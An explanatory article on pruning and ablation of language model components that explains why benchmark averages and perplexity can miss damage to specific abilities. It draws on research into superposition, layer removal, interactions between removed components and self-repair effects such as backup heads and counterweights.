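# Why deleting part of a language model can break abilities nobody tested, and why benchmarks miss the loss

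## What is deleted from a model, and how is the result usually checked?

Pruning permanently removes parts of a trained neural network to save memory or computation. In a large language model, which is a network that predicts how a text continues, these parts are called *components*. They range from single weights (the numbers that training adjusts) through neurons, attention heads and experts to whole layers. Researchers also switch components off in experiments to see what changes. This is called ablation, and it often involves the same arithmetic as pruning.

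The idea of deleting parts of a neural network is older than language models. Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 method that *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) lists among the forerunners, estimated each weight's contribution from the second derivative of the training error. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) later found, surprisingly, that a large share of a trained model's attention heads can be removed with little effect on performance (*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*). They measured performance by scores on chosen tasks, as most pruning research has done since.

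The pressing reason to prune today is memory. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from February 2026, has 122 billion parameters (here, weights). It uses only 10 billion of them for any one token of text, according to NVIDIA's model page, *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B* (2026). The rest must still be kept in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs), because the model may use them for the next token. In *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) attribute 116 billion of the parameters to the experts, the subnetworks the model switches between. They calculate that removing half of the experts would shrink the model from about 240 GB to 125 GB. The freed 115 GB could be used for longer conversations or more users at once.

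The hardware is expensive enough to make pruning attractive. vLLM's guide *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B* lists four H200 or eight H100 GPUs for running the 16-bit version of that model, and a single 80 GB GPU for a version that stores each number in 4 bits. Storing numbers in fewer bits is called quantization, and it is the main alternative to pruning. *UNICOMP*, a comparison of seven compression techniques by von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), found that quantization offered the better overall trade-off. But a developer who has already quantized a model can still prune it.

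### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the network converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

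Each layer has an attention part and then a feed-forward block. If $x$ is the stream on entry, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \mathrm{FF}(x').$$

Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs add up. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It maps the token's vector to a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back into the stream.

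A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The term $\mathrm{FF}(x')$ in the equation above then becomes a weighted sum over the experts:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x') = \sum_k s_k\, \mathrm{E}_k(x').$$

Here $\mathrm{E}_k(x')$ is what expert $k$ computes from the token's stream, and $s_k$ is the share the router assigns to that expert. The shares sum to 1 and are zero for all but the $K$ experts the router ranks highest. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 48 such layers with 256 experts in each, and $K$ is 8.

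### What removal does at each scale

The smallest deletion sets one weight to zero. Unstructured pruning does this to weights scattered across the network. The share of zeroed weights is called the sparsity, so a sparsity of 0.5 means that half the weights are zero. However, a zero still takes up space in the matrix, and ordinary software multiplies by it like any other number. Von Rad and colleagues zeroed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with a method named Wanda. GPU memory use stayed at 20.39 GB, and speed rose only from 41,498 to 42,337 tokens per second. A regular pattern, with two zeros in every four neighbouring weights, raised the speed to 71,194 tokens per second because GPUs have circuits for that pattern, but memory use in their tests still did not change. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) also notes that scattered zeros need special software to be useful.

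Structured pruning takes out whole units, so the matrices really do get smaller. To remove a neuron, a developer deletes the row or column that feeds it and the one that carries its output onwards. Heads are just as simple to describe, because their outputs add. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) attaches a gate $g_h$ to each head,

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x) = \sum_h g_h\, \mathrm{att}_h(x),$$

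and setting $g_h = 0$ strikes one term from the sum while the other terms in that layer stay as they were. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) uses the same multiplication by zero for heads and for blocks of neighbouring neurons. Such a mask is handy for trying out a removal. The saving comes when the developer cuts the corresponding rows and columns out of the matrices.

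Deleting an expert is different because the router picks a replacement. If pruning removes one of the eight experts a token would have gone to, the router uses the expert it ranked ninth and adjusts all eight shares so that they again sum to 1. Tseng and colleagues split the resulting error into substitution error, from swapping one expert's output for another's, and renormalization error, from rescaling the experts that stayed. They argue that the rescaling is usually minor. If all eight of a token's experts survive, the layer's output for that token stays the same, provided that its input from earlier layers is unchanged.

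Removing a whole layer sets its update to zero. The two equations above reduce to $x_{\text{next}} = x$, and the following layer receives the stream without the removed layer's contribution.

In all these cases the shortened network still runs. The vectors keep the size that later layers require, and the network still outputs a probability for every token. A conventional program with a missing function would probably stop with an error message, but a pruned model still produces text, so someone has to check whether the text has become worse.

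### The usual procedure

A developer who prunes a model normally starts by running a sample of text, called a calibration set, through the network and recording what each component does. Wanda and the related method SparseGPT by default take this sample from C4, a collection of web pages. Tseng and colleagues used programming exercises in one set of runs and transcripts of software repair in another. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) cites earlier findings that a pruned model's later scores can vary substantially with the calibration data.

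The developer uses these recordings to compute an importance score for each component, which *Scalpel and Brush* defines as a number showing how much the network will degrade without it. Measuring this directly would mean deleting each component in turn and retesting the model, which is infeasible for billions of weights. The methods therefore estimate it from quantities that are easier to compute, such as the size of a weight, how often the router picks an expert, or how little a layer changes its input. Some methods don't need sample text for this step. *SARATHI* (Behera, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scores neurons from the weights alone and uses a calibration batch only afterwards, to adjust the weights that remain.

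The developer then removes the lowest-scoring components, up to a preset target such as half the weights or a quarter of the layers. When the components are experts, the usual rule is to remove a fixed fraction from each layer. Developers commonly make the whole cut in one pass.

The pruned model may then be trained further so that its remaining parts adapt. According to *Scalpel and Brush*, this often takes too much compute for large language models, and researchers have turned to methods that need only the calibration set. Layer pruning is a partial exception. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed layers and then trained the shortened model on answers written by the original model, using a single 80 GB GPU. They also describe a case that took far more compute, in which a Minitron model lost half its depth and was then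 trained on roughly 94 billion tokens.

The last step is evaluation, and everything that anyone later claims about the pruned model depends on it.

### Perplexity and benchmark averages

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts an existing text. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right),$$

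where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing evenly among ten candidates every time. Lower is better. The check is popular because it is cheap and needs no questions or marked answers, only text. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, is the usual choice.

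Multiple-choice benchmarks are the other standard check. MMLU covers 57 subjects with four options per question. ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short passage, and PIQA and WinoGrande test everyday common sense. Papers often average the scores on several benchmarks. Von Rad and colleagues, for example, express the pruned model's score on each benchmark as a percentage of the original model's score and average the percentages, so 100 means no loss. Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights zeroed by Wanda averaged 83.66 on knowledge benchmarks, although its score on MMLU alone fell by about a third, from 61.38 to 40.59.

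How good a result looks also depends on what it is compared with. Behera and colleagues report competitive perplexity for their method, and benchmark accuracy that matches or exceeds "existing structured pruning baselines". Those baselines are other pruned models, so a method can outperform all of them and still produce a model that performs much worse than the original.

Shrestha and colleagues add mathematics problems, programming tasks and summaries to the usual tests, and Tseng and colleagues add SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software repairs. But von Rad and colleagues judge that much of the compression literature concentrates on WikiText perplexity and benchmarks of factual recall.

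### One question, two ways of marking

In multiple-choice scoring, the testing software usually computes the probability the model assigns to each supplied option as a continuation of the question, then counts the most probable option as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. In open generation, the model receives no options and writes its own answer, which the software compares with the correct one. The simplest way to generate that answer is greedy decoding, which repeatedly takes the most probable next token.

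*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where written answers and multiple-choice scoring give different results. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model correctly writes "Around 1427". After pruning, it writes "the 15th century", which is marked wrong. Under multiple-choice scoring, the pruned model is still marked correct because it gives "Around 1427" the highest probability of the four options.

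There is no contradiction in this. In open generation the first token of the right answer has to beat every other token in the vocabulary, and the Qwen3-8B model that Wen and colleagues mainly tested has 151,936 of them. In the Azores case that token had slipped to third place, which is enough to lose. Under multiple-choice scoring the right answer competes with just three others, and whatever else the model might have preferred to write is out of the running. (The year 1427 does lie in the fifteenth century, so the failed answer is vague rather than false. Marking free text has its own difficulties.)

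Even when the model is shown the answer options, its score depends on how its answers are marked. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that run MMLU. The first compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, the second requires the model to generate the right letter, and the third compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. LLaMA-65B, an unpruned model, scored 0.636, 0.637 and 0.488 respectively. In one example, the model's most probable next word is "Zygote", which is not one of the options. The first program still marks the model right if the correct letter is the most probable of the four, but the second marks it wrong.

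### Three situations behind a stable score

If a developer prunes a model and its benchmark average stays within a point of the original, any particular ability could be in one of three situations.

A stable benchmark score may mean that the ability survived pruning. In that case, the benchmark contained enough questions that depend on the ability, in a form close to how people will use the model, and the pruned model still answers them correctly. Readers tend to assume this explanation.

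It is also possible that pruning damaged the ability but no question tested it. When Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B to a sparsity of 0.5, accuracy in open generation fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Anyone testing only in English would have seen the small drop and had no reason to suspect the larger one in Swahili.

A benchmark can also miss a loss because too few of its questions test the ability. Suppose ten questions in a 1,000-question test require converting between units. A model that used to get all ten right and now gets none loses one percentage point. At 70% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.4 points, so a one-point drop is not a clear sign that the model has lost an ability.

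The remedies differ. Adding more unit conversions to the test would reveal the loss in the last example, but adding more English questions of any kind would not reveal the damage to Swahili.

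## Why can removing one component damage unrelated abilities?

None of the importance scores described above is specific to one ability, so a developer who deletes the lowest-scoring weights or layers can unintentionally damage the model's Swahili or arithmetic. Two properties of trained networks help explain this. One component often serves several unrelated functions. Also, the layers after a deleted one learned to work with a residual stream that included its contribution.

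### More features than dimensions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a neural network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "a bracket is still open". If every feature had its own neuron, deleting a neuron would remove only one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The paper proposes that this happens because of *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

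To find out when this happens, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions makes their directions overlap, so a feature that is present also produces weak signals for some of the others. This interference stays low as long as features seldom occur together, because a nonlinear function can then filter out the weak signals.

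A real network has thousands of dimensions and far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved that with $d$ neurons and $n$ well-spread feature directions, a simple readout identifies the features present with high probability if the expected number of features present is at most on the order of $d/\log n$.

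They illustrate the idea with three colours in two dimensions, an example small enough to work out by hand what a deletion does. The colours get three directions, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{red}} = (1, 0), \quad w_{\text{green}} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_{\text{blue}} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The network stores a colour by multiplying each of these vectors by the amount of red, green or blue it represents, then adding the results. To read back one of those amounts, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that component's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. Pure green gives dot products of −0.5 for red, 1 for green and −0.5 for blue, so setting the negative values to zero correctly leaves only green. If all three are present at full strength, the vectors cancel and all three readouts are zero, so the scheme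 works only when few features are active at once.

Suppose a developer deletes one of the two neurons, which sets its coordinate to zero. The table gives the readout in the order red, green, blue.

| Colour present | Both neurons | Second neuron deleted | First neuron deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Green | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| Blue | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.75 |

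Without the second neuron, green and blue have the same stored vector, $(-0.5, 0)$, and no later part of the network can separate them. Red is unharmed, so the network would still score perfectly on a test of only red inputs. Deleting the first neuron erases red and also takes a quarter off green and blue. Someone who studied that neuron might still conclude that it is the "red neuron", because it lies exactly along the red direction.

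It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later researchers have tried to count the functions of components in actual language models.

### How many functions does one component serve?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour on both. This causal definition is the relevant one for pruning, but many counts of polysemantic neurons are based only on activations, which is a weaker criterion. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), for instance, identified the 30% of neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, that were most active for each class of text in several datasets. On IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, the sets for the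 two classes overlapped by more than 60%. This is weak evidence that unrelated abilities share neurons, because two random sets of that size would overlap by 30%, and positive and negative reviews share a lot of vocabulary.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found another way such counts can mislead. In its tests with ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared only a word form. A neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" may simply be detecting the word.

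In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) deleted chosen attention heads in six Llama and Qwen models by setting their output to zero, then tested the models again. They found a few "universal heads" whose loss damages several abilities at once. The table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, after each of four such heads was removed on its own. L0 is the first layer and L1 the second. The general score is the average of HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions).

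| Head removed | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, L0H31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and removing just one, L1H29, leaves it close to useless. On mathematics problems it often repeats a single sentence, and on one set of programming tasks it writes the same function for checking prime numbers whatever the task. That damage is obvious, but the last row is more troubling for a developer who relies on general benchmarks, because the general score drops by 1.9 points while the code score drops by 44.5.

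The same experiments are also the best argument against the idea that everything in a network is entangled. Bair and colleagues found heads that matter mostly for one kind of task. Zeroing the five most important mathematics heads in Qwen-2.5-7B lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 60.5 points, but lowered the general score by only 1.0 point. They conclude that transformers organise some abilities in a modular way, and that larger models do so more strongly. But they excluded the universal heads from this comparison, so it describes only the separable part of the network. The small drop in the general score also makes the mathematics loss as hard to notice as any loss caused by abilities sharing components.

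The router in a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few experts, but in two open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, the experts specialise only weakly by subject. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations into separate features, to find the 20 features that best predict when the router picks a given expert. It then grouped those features by meaning. If an expert handled a single subject, such as medicine or code, all 20 would fall into one group. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with 16.6 for a random assignment. These counts cover only how tokens are routed, so they do not show what the model would lose if an expert were removed.

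Lasy and colleagues also suggest that the functions sharing an expert tend to be unrelated because subjects that often appear in the same text would interfere with each other inside one expert. Training may add to this effect, because it usually penalises uneven use of the experts. When a small training batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to spread text on one subject over many experts. If this argument is right, an expert's functions are unlikely to appear together in one narrow benchmark.

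*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports similar results for a model with 8,192 very small experts. Based on manual inspection of the ten words that each expert most strongly promotes, about 15% of the experts each fit a single clear category, and 65% were moderately polysemantic.

Neurons inside experts appear to be more specialised than those in ordinary feed-forward blocks. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a single neuron from an expert was often nearly enough to detect a concept, whereas one from an ordinary block usually did much worse. An expert can still have many functions, because it can contain many neurons that each do a different thing. Deleting the expert removes all of those functions together.

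Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much different subjects rely on the same neurons. For each subject, such as mathematics, medicine or code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in a layer that contributed most to the layer's output. In six models, the sets selected from two samples of text on the same subject overlapped by 58–74%. For different subjects the overlap was 15–24%, well above the 6.25% expected by chance. Any two subjects thus rely mostly on different neurons. But across all nine groups of text compared, some of which covered the same subject in a different format, most of a group's important neurons were also important to at least one other group. On average, only 28–40% were important to that group alone.

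They also compared multiple-choice questions with tasks in which the model writes its own answer, within the same category of content or language. The neurons important for each format overlapped by only 35% on average, while two samples in the same format overlapped by 61–67%. A developer who checks a pruned model only with multiple-choice questions is therefore testing a partly different set of neurons from the ones the model uses to write answers.

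### Later layers receive altered input

Deleting a component can also damage functions it does not perform. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so it can influence any later component, even one many layers away, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) puts the number of candidate connections between components that write to the stream and components that read from it in the billions.

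Let $u_l$ be the vector that layer $l$ adds to the stream in the original model, and $\bar u_l$ what the same layer adds once a developer has removed layer $s$. At the end of the network, the difference between the original stream $h$ and the altered stream $\bar h$ is

$$h - \bar h = u_s + \sum_{l > s} (u_l - \bar u_l).$$

The first term is the missing contribution. The sum is the total change in the later layers, whose weights are intact.

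Deleting one layer can stop a neuron in a later layer from firing. Suppose a neuron in layer 20 takes a signal from the stream, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive. The signal is 1.5, of which 0.6 comes from layer 5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. If a developer deletes layer 5, the signal falls to 0.9 and the neuron outputs nothing. A 40% drop in the input has eliminated the output, and a developer who inspected layer 20 would find nothing wrong with it.

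The deletion can also affect components that never used layer 5's signal. In the models discussed here, each attention part and each feed-forward block first rescales the stream to a standard size. Removing a large contribution changes the stream's size before rescaling, so everything else that later layers read is scaled differently.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the later changes directly in Llama-3.1-70B. They ran ten GSM8K problems through the model, repeated the runs with one layer skipped, and recorded the relative change in what each later layer added, $\lVert u_l - \bar u_l \rVert / \lVert u_l \rVert$. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect on them. The layers in the second half were still just as important for the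 model's output probabilities. It seems that these late layers work fairly independently of each other, so the damage from removing one comes mostly from the first term of the equation.

In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on the later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The first half therefore produces most of the information that the model carries from earlier tokens to later ones.

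They recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems because a later layer might depend on an earlier one only rarely. Their results therefore show that the dependence exists in this model, but not how often it matters.

### Removing one layer at a time

Shrestha and colleagues studied how such a removal affects the answers a model writes. They used three instruction-tuned models from different families, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and deleted one layer at a time, restoring it before deleting the next. They generally excluded the first layer because removing it gave such poor results. They tested each shortened model on three tasks: GSM8K; HumanEval+, in which the model writes short programs that software then runs against tests; and XSUM, which asks for summaries of news articles.

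Some layers could be removed with little effect, including early layers in Qwen and some of the deeper ones in Llama. Removing certain others caused sharp drops on GSM8K and HumanEval+. Which layers caused these drops depended on the model and the task. The most visible arithmetic failures came from removing a deeper layer in Qwen and a layer near the middle in Llama. A developer can't assume that layers safe to remove from one model are safe to remove from another.

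Summarisation stayed largely stable unless a removal disrupted every kind of text, so most of these models would have passed if XSUM had been the only test.

In one math problem, a man buys 4 chickens and later has eight times as many, each of which lays 6 eggs a day. A pruned model chose the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong. It correctly found that he has 32 chickens, but then gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and multiplied 364 by 7 to get 2,448 instead of 2,548. In a programming task, a pruned model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one, which stops the program from running. Errors of this kind rose sharply when Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 from Qwen. In Mistral, they also saw badly formed markers around blocks of code. These can make the testing software reject an answer even if the code inside is correct, so part of a drop in a coding score may come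 from formatting errors.

A model can go wrong at many points in a long answer, so it might fail because it can no longer sustain a chain of reasoning, even if its arithmetic is intact. Shrestha and colleagues therefore ran a control with 200 simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, each with three single-digit numbers and a single-digit answer. Without having the model generate any text, they checked whether it assigned the correct digit the highest next-token probability among the digits 0 to 9. They also measured how much the correct digit's log-probability had changed from its value in the unpruned model.

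Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both measures, at the same positions where removal lowered GSM8K scores. Long answers cannot explain these drops because the test had none. The loss affects the calculation itself, or at least the path from reading a short sum to producing its first digit, and this test cannot narrow it down further. The unpruned Llama gets only about 60% of such sums right in this format, and with 200 sums the standard error is about 3.5 points, so small differences between layers mean little.

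Earlier work had mostly blamed a different fault, repetition. Pruned models tend to get stuck in loops, repeating the same words without ever reaching an answer. Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how often four-token sequences recurred within an answer and how much the answers resembled each other. Repetition and low scores did coincide in some cases, such as Qwen without layer 2. But near the sharp drops in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely normal while the answers were wrong, so fluent text doesn't show that a pruned model can still calculate. In Mistral without layer 24, repetition rose sharply but the scores held, because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling.

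### Does a drop show where an ability is stored?

A layer whose removal destroys arithmetic may do the calculation, supply a signal that a later layer needs for it, or keep the stream at the size that later layers were trained with. All three would produce the same drop, so the experiments do not show that the middle layers of Llama contain its arithmetic. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues similarly that if an attention head has several functions, ablation can establish that the head is important but not what it does.

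Without head L0H31 in the table above, Llama loses 47 points on code, yet Bair and colleagues found that the head attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. They suspect that it helps other heads direct their attention there when nothing else in the text is relevant. If so, the head contains no knowledge of programming. When they instead kept the heads that mattered for a task and disabled most of the others, the model performed poorly, so an ability depends on much more than the heads most specific to it.

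Researchers can explain a loss better when they also examine which inputs a component uses. Two heads in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B together account for a loss of 35 points on GSM8K. According to an earlier study that Bair and colleagues cite, one head tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Shrestha and colleagues have no similar explanation for the layers they removed. They call their single-layer removals diagnostic rather than predictive, and they do not claim that the effects add up when several layers are removed at once.

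## Does removing components one at a time show what removing several will do?

Shrestha and colleagues put each layer back before deleting the next one, but a developer who prunes a model removes all the lowest-scoring components together. Most importance scores still measure the effect of removing one component alone. Relying on them is safe only if the damage from removing several components equals the sum of the damage from removing each one separately.

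Let $c$ be the rise in the model's loss after a removal, where the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. The *interaction* of two components $i$ and $j$ is

$$c(i,j) - c(i) - c(j).$$

If the interaction between two components is zero, removing both raises the loss by the sum of the two separate increases. Suppose that removing one layer raises the loss by 0.05, removing its neighbour raises it by 0.07, and removing both raises it by 0.30. The interaction is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, so 60% of the increase appears in neither single test. Someone who added the two results would expect perplexity to rise by 13%, but it would rise by 35%.

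Suppose that removing either a main component or its backup raises the loss by only 0.01, because the other can do the work, but removing both raises it by 0.90. The interaction is 0.88. Adding the two single-removal results predicts a 2% rise in perplexity, but the actual rise is about 146%. Both components would also sit near the bottom of any ranking based on single removals, so a developer would probably delete both.

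Interactions can be negative too. If removing either of two layers already ruins the model, removing both can't make it much worse, so adding up the damage from each removal alone overstates the combined damage.

A model with 32 layers allows 32 single removals, 496 pairs and about 10.5 million ways to remove eight layers, so developers score layers one at a time instead of testing every combination. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) states that the damage from removing several layers generally does not equal the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, because removing a layer changes the input to later layers. The size and direction of the error in that sum depend on what the other components do after a removal.

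### Why a single removal can look harmless

If removing a component doesn't worsen a model's test results, the component may do nothing. It may also do something that the test text never required, or other components may have made up for the loss. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*, and they came across it while using ablation to work out what individual attention heads do.

In an early case, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found attention heads that copy the name into the answer. When they ablated those heads, other heads in later layers, which they called *backup* heads, did more of the copying.

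McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. Both use the *logit*, the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when a researcher replaces the layer's output with its output for another prompt.

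McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though removal might also disrupt later layers. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then added much more to the answer than before. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The repair was typically incomplete.

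Nobody had trained the model to withstand such damage. Wang and colleagues had suspected that this resilience came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest, as a conjecture, that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor networks that still work without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads instead of whole layers, and general training text instead of factual prompts. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, repair could be close to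 zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair is partial and noisy, and probably has no single explanation.

They did identify two mechanisms. One is the rescaling step before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that is left, including other components' support for the same answer. On average, this offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they advise readers to treat as a rough indication. Pruning can strengthen this effect, because setting a head's output to zero can shrink the stream more than replacing it with another typical output. For one head in the last layer of a small model, zeroing the output sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had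 been supporting that token.

They call the other mechanism *anti-erasure*. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response, for a net effect of $0.3x$. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one no longer subtracts $0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons do much of the anti-erasure, but they differ between prompts. In one model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

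Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small copy names on more general text even when the model is intact. A developer who tested these heads only on sentences about Mary and John might think they were unnecessary, remove them, and damage name copying elsewhere.

### Backup or counterweight?

The two mechanisms, a backup and a later component that subtracts (a *counterweight*), lead to different predictions about removing components together. In this example, the main component adds 1 to the logit of the right answer. A pure backup adds 0 while the main component is active and 1 when it is removed. A counterweight subtracts 0.7 while the main component is active. The table gives the combined contribution of each pair.

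| Deleted | Main and backup | Main and counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.3 |
| Main component | 1 | 0 |
| Its partner | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With a backup, deleting either component alone leaves the logit unchanged, but deleting both removes the pair's whole contribution. With a counterweight, deleting the main component alone already produces the full loss of 0.3, and deleting the counterweight as well makes no further difference. Applied to the lost logit, the formula above gives an interaction of 1 for the backup pair and 0.7 for the counterweight pair. But the backup pair is the only one where single deletions fail to reveal the loss from deleting both components.

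Deleting only the component that counteracts the main one raises the right answer's logit, which would look like an improvement in a test. On a prompt where the main component supports a wrong answer, the same deletion would raise the wrong answer's logit.

Weakening the main component gradually could show which account is right. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal has fallen to some threshold, while a counterweight should change in proportion from the start. Deleting the main component completely can't distinguish the two accounts, because under both the partner should contribute more afterwards.

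In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this on four instruction-tuned models. They gave each model pairs of statements that differed only in one fact, and asked whether each statement was true or false. In every model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. They then adjusted the signal in these core neurons with a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, a neuron has its normal value. At 0, its value is midway between those for the true and the false statement, so it no longer distinguishes them. At −1, it has the value for the opposite statement. They point out that ordinary ablation also applies a dose on this scale, but the dose varies from prompt to prompt and researchers don't choose it.

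For a later neuron $r$, they measured how much it contributed to the correct verdict at each dose and fitted a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The term $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the neuron contributes without the core's signal. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the neuron is a counterweight, and removing the signal (going from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 0$) raises its contribution by $|\gamma_r|$. The rise looks like a repair, but the neuron's contribution still follows the same rule as in the intact model.

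Of 81 later neurons and similar small units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were *relays*, whose support falls with the core's. The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, also predicted the responses at ½ and −½, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. Sudden switching should have produced larger errors. In GPT-2 Small, where the idea of backup heads began, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the repair that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the tasks and measurements differ.

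This is good evidence, at least for this task, against the idea that a dormant spare component becomes active after damage. It is weaker evidence that all self-repair is the release of an opposing force. The label "counterweight" depends only on the slope, so it also covers a head that supports the answer in the intact model and supports it more when the signal fades. For pruning, such a head is still a partial backup. The ratio of 52 to 16 also comes from units that Ahmad and colleagues chose because their output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsehood. They tested one kind of question and read the answer from a single token.

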